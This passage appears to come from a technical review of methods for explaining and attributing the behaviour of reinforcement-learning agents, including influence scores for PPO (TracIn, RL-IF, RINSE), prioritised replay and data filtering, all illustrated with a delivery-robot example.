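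On simulated household tasks, an agent trained with REVEAL-IT succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 4% for an agent trained with the same basic algorithm alone. Replacing the part that picks out important updates with one of two existing methods lowered the success rate to 64% or 52%. On six standard control tasks, each tried with three learning algorithms, REVEAL-IT improved the score in 11 of 18 cases while using 10% to 20% less training.

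These results show that the method can help train agents, but not that its explanations are correct. An agent trained on the same subtasks in random order would be a fairer comparison than the basic algorithm, because it would separate the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of splitting up the task. Ao and colleagues could test whether the highlighted updates gave the agent a skill by undoing them and checking whether the agent loses that skill, then undoing equally large updates elsewhere for comparison.

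Explanations used to guide training are no longer post hoc, because they change the policy they describe. In *Explain to Gain*, for example, Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues (2025) use measures from explanation research to adjust the learning algorithm's settings during training. They report better performance on a pole-balancing task and a taxi task.

### Tracking what drives learning

The network-attack study directly compares a post hoc method with a record of training. Goel and colleagues applied LIME to their agent at episodes 10 and 25. At episode 10, the scores were spread over several features, including successful probes for Windows machines. By episode 25, successful probes for Linux machines dominated. The agent's Q-values, averaged over states, changed in much the same way, with the Linux probe becoming the highest-valued action by episode 25.

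The researchers correctly object that LIME can't show how this preference formed, but a series of average Q-values doesn't show that either. It only shows more precisely when the preference appeared. The researchers rate their framework's usefulness for diagnosis as high and LIME's as low, but these are their own judgements, and they acknowledge that the methods don't measure the same thing.

An agent trained with a different algorithm also came to prefer the Linux probe in this network. The two agents' policies weren't identical, but this is a modest real example of different kinds of training leading to the same preferred action.

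The framework adds more when it records signals from the learning process. In a network of 500 machines, one agent's entropy was high until episode 18 and fell almost to zero by episode 25, meaning the agent had nearly stopped trying different actions. Its reward collapsed only afterwards. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent favoured the same action, connecting to a code-storage service. A developer watching entropy would therefore have had an earlier warning than one watching the reward.

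Goel and colleagues call this a causal ordering and treat the loss of exploration as the origin of the failure. Entropy dropped before reward collapsed, so the collapse can't have caused the drop. But a few badly sized updates could have caused both. Restarting from episode 18 with a larger exploration bonus would test their explanation.

They came closer to such a test with *prioritised experience replay*. Many agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. With this technique, they choose steps with large temporal-difference errors more often:

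$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\beta}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon_0$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability of choosing step $i$, and $\epsilon_0$ is a small number that gives every step some chance. With $\beta = 0.6$, the value used in the study, a step with ten times the error is about four times as likely to be chosen. The technique should speed up learning by choosing steps with large errors more often.

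In the networks of 100 and 500 machines, agents that used it earned less than agents that didn't, and their errors stayed high for longer. Because the comparison switches one part of training on and off, it is better evidence of a cause than any series of checkpoints. The researchers attribute the result to the agents repeatedly replaying surprising steps that no longer mattered. They infer this from the recorded priorities and Q-values, and didn't test it, for example by deleting old steps from the agents' memory.

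Even a successful test of that kind would explain the effect of a training setting, not of particular experiences. It could show that a robot learned badly because of how it replayed past experiences, but not whether it avoids SHORT because of eight particular falls. Influence scores address that question directly by estimating how much individual experiences contributed to a behaviour.

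## Tracing a policy to the experience that formed it

Of the two delivery robots with identical policies, one learned to avoid SHORT on ice by falling eight times. The falls lowered its estimate for SHORT from 10 to 5.96, just below LONG's 6. To find out how much the third fall mattered, a developer could delete it from the recordings and train a copy of the robot on the rest. Seven falls lower the estimate only to 6.38, so the copy still takes SHORT, and the third fall looks decisive. But if the copy makes its own trips after the deletion, it takes SHORT on the next icy day, falls again and switches to LONG, which gives it the same policy as the original.

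*Data attribution* estimates how much each piece of training experience contributed to a later behaviour. The developer's two methods agree for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, but they can differ in *online* reinforcement learning, where each record changes the policy that collects later records.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls the first method *replay* and the second an *intervention*, and proves that they can disagree even about whether a record helped. In the proof, a learner chooses between two options that nearly always give a reward, and it has just received one from the first. It takes smaller learning steps after likely choices than after unlikely ones. With a high learning rate, giving the first reward more weight therefore makes the next rewarded step less favourable to the first option, whichever option the learner picks. Replay counts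 only this effect, so it gives the reward a negative influence on the final probability of the first option. But the extra weight also makes the learner more likely to pick the first option again. An intervention counts this effect too, which makes the influence positive.

Rege also proves that the gap between the two methods shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as no action's probability gets close to 0 or 1. The robot with eight falls doesn't meet this condition. It always takes the route with the higher estimate, so its probabilities are 0 and 1, and they swap when the other route's estimate becomes higher.

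In principle, a researcher can estimate the effect of an intervention from recordings of the original run alone. If the learner affects later data only through known action probabilities, the researcher can give more weight to the recorded trips that the altered robot would have made more often. But this works only if the original robot had some chance of making every trip the altered one might make. Once the original robot has stopped taking SHORT on ice, for example, it makes no more trips of that kind to reweight.

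### One round of training at a time

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by tracing influence within a single round of training. Their method is for *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, a popular algorithm for training both game-playing agents and language models. In each round, a PPO agent collects a batch of records with its current policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and makes several passes over the batch to update its weights. It tries to maximise

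$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage, $\pi_{\theta_k}$ is the policy that collected the batch, and $\rho$ is the updated policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by that of $\pi_{\theta_k}$. Clipping removes any gain from moving $\rho$ outside a narrow range around 1, which limits how much the policy changes in one round.

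The batch stays fixed until the round ends, so deleting one record can't change the others. Hu and colleagues score each record by its effect on one of two targets:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big]$$

The action target measures how likely the agent is to take a particular action in a particular state. Any smooth function of the policy could replace it, including a behaviour measure like those Rachum and colleagues define. The return target is a proxy for the agent's expected return, which is hard to use directly because it is noisy and depends on data the changing policy has yet to collect. The return target rises when the policy gives more probability to actions with positive advantages. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is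 the policy at the start of the round, so the batch can supply the states, actions and advantages.

The score adapts TracIn, a method for models trained on fixed data. For record $z_i$, it is

$$I_i = \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_j, z_i)$$

where the sum covers the update steps that used the record. Training on the record moves the weights along the second gradient, and moving them along the first would raise the target fastest. If the two point in similar directions, the score is positive and the record helped. A negative score means that it did harm.

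Suppose an early version of the robot has a single weight $\theta$ and takes LONG on ice with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The weight starts at 0, so each route has a probability of 0.5. The expected return is 4, but the robot takes SHORT and falls, for a return of −2, so the record's advantage is −2 − 4 = −6. Raising $\theta$ lowers the log-probability of SHORT at a rate of 0.5, so the record's gradient is −6 × (−0.5) = 3. The target, the log-probability of LONG, rises with $\theta$ at a rate of 0.5, so the score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

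With a learning rate of 0.1, the score predicts that the log-probability of LONG will rise by 0.15. The update actually moves $\theta$ to 0.3 and the probability of LONG to 0.574, which raises the log-probability by about 0.139. The prediction is slightly too high because it approximates a curve with a straight line, and the error would grow with larger steps.

### Misleading advantage estimates

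Hu and colleagues used the return target to find the records that harmed learning most. In FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, these were often steps away from the goal with positive estimated advantages, or steps towards it with negative ones. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only part of a room, the harmful records also included steps away from the goal with positive estimated advantages.

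The researchers checked the FrozenLake estimates by averaging the actual returns that followed each action. Many of the most harmful records had an estimated advantage with the wrong sign and a large error. The delivery robot could produce such a record by luck if it takes SHORT on ice, gets through safely and earns 10 when the estimated return was 4, which gives the record an advantage of +6. Over many trips, SHORT earns 4 on average and LONG earns 6, so SHORT's true advantage is −1 for a robot that picks each equally often. Training on the lucky trip makes the robot more likely to take the dangerous route.

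The return target relies on advantage estimates, even though it is used to help find errors in those same estimates. Hu and colleagues argue that individual errors mostly cancel out over the whole batch, provided that training is improving the policy overall. Their results support both the claim and its condition. When they repeated a training round without any of the negatively scored records, the agent usually did better than with the full batch, while removing a similar number of records at random usually made the agent do worse. But in a round of a driving game where ordinary training had lowered the return, removing the negatively scored records didn't help.

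### Three phases in learning a behaviour

Hu and colleagues used the action target to follow how an agent in the driving game learned to slow down behind another car. In each round, they looked at the records that most raised the probability of slowing down in one such situation, and found three phases.

At first, the most helpful records were those in which the agent slowed down with a positive advantage or took another action with a negative one. The situation hardly mattered, so a record of slowing down on an empty road could make the agent more likely to slow down behind a car. Later, the most helpful records came mainly from situations in which the agent was also close behind another car. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and the pattern became noisy.

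To measure the shift, the researchers linked similar records in a graph and calculated its *roughness*:

$$\text{roughness} = \frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}} s_{km}\,(u_k - u_m)^2}{\sum_{\text{pairs}} s_{km}}$$

Here $u_k$ is the rescaled score of record $k$, and $s_{km}$ is larger when records $k$ and $m$ are more similar. Both sums run over all pairs of linked records. Roughness is low when similar records have similar scores. Roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and then stayed low. The same happened in Acrobot, a game where the goal is to swing up a jointed arm.

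This shows how a behaviour forms in more detail than a series of saliency maps can, because it links each stage to particular records. But the researchers judged similarity using the fully trained network, so the graph reflects distinctions the agent may not have made early in training. They also didn't delete the records from similar situations to see whether the agent then failed to learn when to slow down. The phases describe the scores in two games, and it isn't clear how widely they apply.

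### Following a record through later rounds

A score for one round misses whatever a record does afterwards. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to estimate the effect of removing one use of a record on the policy many rounds later:

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z^*; f) = f\big(\tilde\theta_T^{\,-z^*}\big) - f(\theta_T)$$

Here $\theta_T$ denotes the final weights, and $\tilde\theta_T^{\,-z^*}$ denotes the weights that training would have produced without that use of record $z^*$, allowing for any changes this would have caused in the data collected later. Removing that use is an intervention in Rege's sense. LOO stands for "leave one out".

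The formula measures the effect of removing a record, whereas Hu and colleagues measure the effect of training on it. That difference would reverse the sign of the score, but Liu and colleagues also put a minus sign in front of the return target, so a negative score still marks a harmful record.

Retraining once for every record would take far too long, so their estimator, RL-IF, tracks a small change in the weights instead. Removing the record shifts the weights by $\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z^*)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ is the number of records in an update and $\ell$ is the loss, which training minimises. The shift then changes with every later update $j$ in round $t$:

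$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{b}H_t^{(j)}\Big)\Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}$$

$$B_t^{(j)} = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x} g_x\,h_x^\top$$

The first term is the *optimisation effect*. Later updates start from different weights, so the same data changes the weights differently, and the matrix of second derivatives $H$ describes this difference. The second term is the *sampling effect*. If the weights at the start of the round differ by $\Delta_t^{(0)}$, the policy would collect different data. For each record $x$ in the update, $g_x$ is the gradient of the loss, and $h_x$ is the gradient of the log-probability of collecting $x$. The sampling effect is absent in the record's own round, because that batch has already been collected. The final score is $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_T) \cdot \Delta_T$. One backward pass through the saved training run produces the scores for all records.

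The one-weight robot shows both effects. Suppose it makes a second icy trip, on which LONG has an advantage of 2 and SHORT ends in another fall with an advantage of −6. If the second trip stays as recorded, the first fall raises the final $\theta$ by 0.310 on average. The difference shrinks to 0.296 if the robot without the first fall makes its own second trip, because that robot is more likely to take SHORT and fall, which brings its $\theta$ closer to the other robot's. The sampling effect therefore reduces the first fall's influence by about 5%.

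Liu and colleagues show why later rounds matter in LunarLander. They removed single records from training and measured the effect over increasing numbers of rounds. Two of the records looked harmful at first but helped in the long run. In their example, a move that steadies the lander may not help until the agent has also learned to finish the landing. Similarly, taking LONG may not help until the robot can drive the detour well. Measuring over only one round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

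### How well the scores predict retraining

To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues trained agents for two rounds on HalfCheetah and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They removed 100 random sets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each set, letting the altered policies collect new data. They then compared the observed effect of removing each set with the sum of its records' scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked the sets in the same order as the observed effects.

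| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| One-round score (TracIn) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than the one-round score, whose result on Ant was no better than chance given its margin of error. But these correlations are still weak, since a rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks. At the batch sizes listed in the paper, each set also held half of all the records from two rounds. The test therefore shows that the scores are slightly informative about large groups of records, but it doesn't show that the score of any one record is right.

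Random variation between training runs probably explains part of the weakness. When the researchers kept later data fixed, RL-IF's scores for single records closely matched the results of retraining, and the match declined only slowly over five rounds. The method seems to work well under that condition but to be much less reliable once the agent gathers new data.

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference on Ant or HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues also prove that it remains a limited correction under certain conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks from round to round. But it mattered in FrozenLake, where they removed single records and let later data change. The full estimate there correlated at 0.69 with the measured effects, compared with 0.54 for the one-round score and 0.46 for the version without the sampling effect, though the two lower figures have wide margins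 of error. The learning rate in FrozenLake was 50 times as high as in the other two tasks, which fits Rege's result that the gap between replay and intervention grows with the learning rate.

### Filtering out harmful records

Both teams used their scores to improve training. Hu and colleagues removed some of the negatively scored records before updating the policy in each round. With this filter, agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training.

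Liu and colleagues' method, RINSE, works over several rounds:

1. It trains the agent normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the return falls.
2. It scores every record from those rounds by its effect on the last policy, ignoring the sampling effect to save time.
3. It discards a fraction of the records with the most negative scores.
4. It returns to the policy from before the first round and retrains it on the remaining records.

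They report that this reduced the batches of experience needed to match ordinary training by 42.8% on average, though the figures in their table average about 44%. The table below gives the data and time that each filter needed, as a percentage of what ordinary PPO needed:

| Task | Data, one-round filter | Data, RINSE | Time, one-round filter | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86.3 | 74.9 | 110.2 | 103.0 |
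| HalfCheetah | 57.7 | 45.4 | 75.0 | 63.9 |
| LunarLander | 52.6 | 49.8 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 74.8 | 47.1 | 94.9 | 67.9 |
| Hopper | 72.2 | 63.9 | 94.5 | 88.9 |
| FrozenLake | 64.2 | 53.5 | 133.4 | 116.3 |

RINSE reduced training time by less than it reduced the amount of data needed, because scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer. On Ant and FrozenLake, it took longer than ordinary training. The saving in data would matter most for something like a real delivery robot, where every trip is slow and a fall is expensive.

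Liu and colleagues also tried RINSE on a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, which they trained to continue text without toxic language. One classifier supplied the reward, and a different one scored the model's responses to new prompts. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter. At the same level of toxicity, the model's text was also slightly more fluent and varied, so the drop in toxicity didn't come from worse writing.

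The size of the advantage over the one-round filter depends on the settings. Hu and colleagues trained the same model for a similar task, and their filter cut the total running time to about a quarter. In Liu and colleagues' newer experiment, training with that filter was only slightly faster than ordinary training. Hu and colleagues removed about half of each batch, whereas Liu and colleagues set both filters to discard 10%. The batch sizes also differed.

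### Does better training confirm the explanation?

If removing the records that a method scores as harmful improves training, the scores must contain some information about harm, especially since random removal does worse. But the improvement is only weak evidence that any single score is accurate. On Ant, RINSE more than doubled the highest reward that ordinary training reached, although the underlying scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the effects of retraining. A filter can work well if its mistakes average out over thousands of records, but a developer who wants to know whether one particular fall mattered can't rely on that averaging.

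Hu and colleagues found that removing all the negatively scored records often didn't work best. In LunarLander, removing the worst eighth of them reduced the rounds needed by 28% on average, while removing all of them reduced the rounds by only 9%. Some scores may be wrong, and the effects of removing records may not simply add up. Records can depend on each other, so one that looks harmful in the full batch may become useful once others are gone.

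A filter can also succeed without measuring influence. Hu and colleagues tested simple rules that discard records whose estimated advantage has the wrong sign. In FrozenLake, these rules worked about as well as the gradient-based influence scores. In MiniGrid, they did worse than no filter, perhaps because the agent rarely visits the same state twice, which makes the true advantages hard to estimate. The influence scores are more widely useful, but their success in FrozenLake alone couldn't have shown that they measure influence.

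In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) applied one-round scores to language models solving maths, physics and everyday reasoning problems. They compared each attempt's gradient with the gradient from a separate set of worked solutions, and dropped attempts with negative scores. Their method did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons, and removing attempts at random did worse. Among attempts that reached the right answer, those with negative scores more often contained faulty, nonsensical or missing steps.

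Shu and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores detect bad reasoning. But an attempt that skips steps also differs in style from a full worked solution, and that difference alone may make its gradient point the other way. They didn't compare the scores with the results of retraining, which would show whether the dropped attempts made the models worse.

Better returns are also evidence only about the scores computed for return. To check an explanation of why the robot takes LONG on ice, a developer would have to remove the records with the highest scores for that action, resume training and see whether the robot becomes less likely to take LONG. Removing the same number of other records would provide a comparison.

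### Limits of the methods

Both frameworks cover only PPO, and RL-IF needs a version that penalises large policy changes instead of clipping them, because clipping makes the objective's slope change abruptly. Both also assume that small changes have proportional effects, an assumption that becomes less accurate with large updates or over many rounds.

Their mathematics also assumes plain gradient descent, but many agents learn with *adaptive optimisers* such as Adam, which use past gradients to adjust the step size for each weight. Liu and colleagues list Adam as the optimiser for both Ant and HalfCheetah, so this mismatch may have contributed to the weak correlations there.

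Agents that replay stored experiences, unlike PPO, need a different method. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate each experience's influence on such agents without retraining them. Each experience updates only part of the network, and the part it never updated shows how the agent might perform without it. The designer has to set this up before training. The part that wasn't updated still learned from data that the whole agent collected, so the experience may still have affected it indirectly.

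RL-IF needs the weights and data from every update it traces, so only someone who saved them during training can use it. Even a perfect leave-one-out score could mislead the developer who asks about the eight falls. If any one fall were removed and the robot continued training, it would fall again, so each fall would score close to zero. Removing all eight would only delay the switch to LONG until the robot had fallen eight more times. The robot avoids SHORT because of the pit, and any eight falls would have taught it to do so. Replay instead measures what the recorded falls did in this particular run, where all eight were needed for the switch because seven left the estimate at 6.38.
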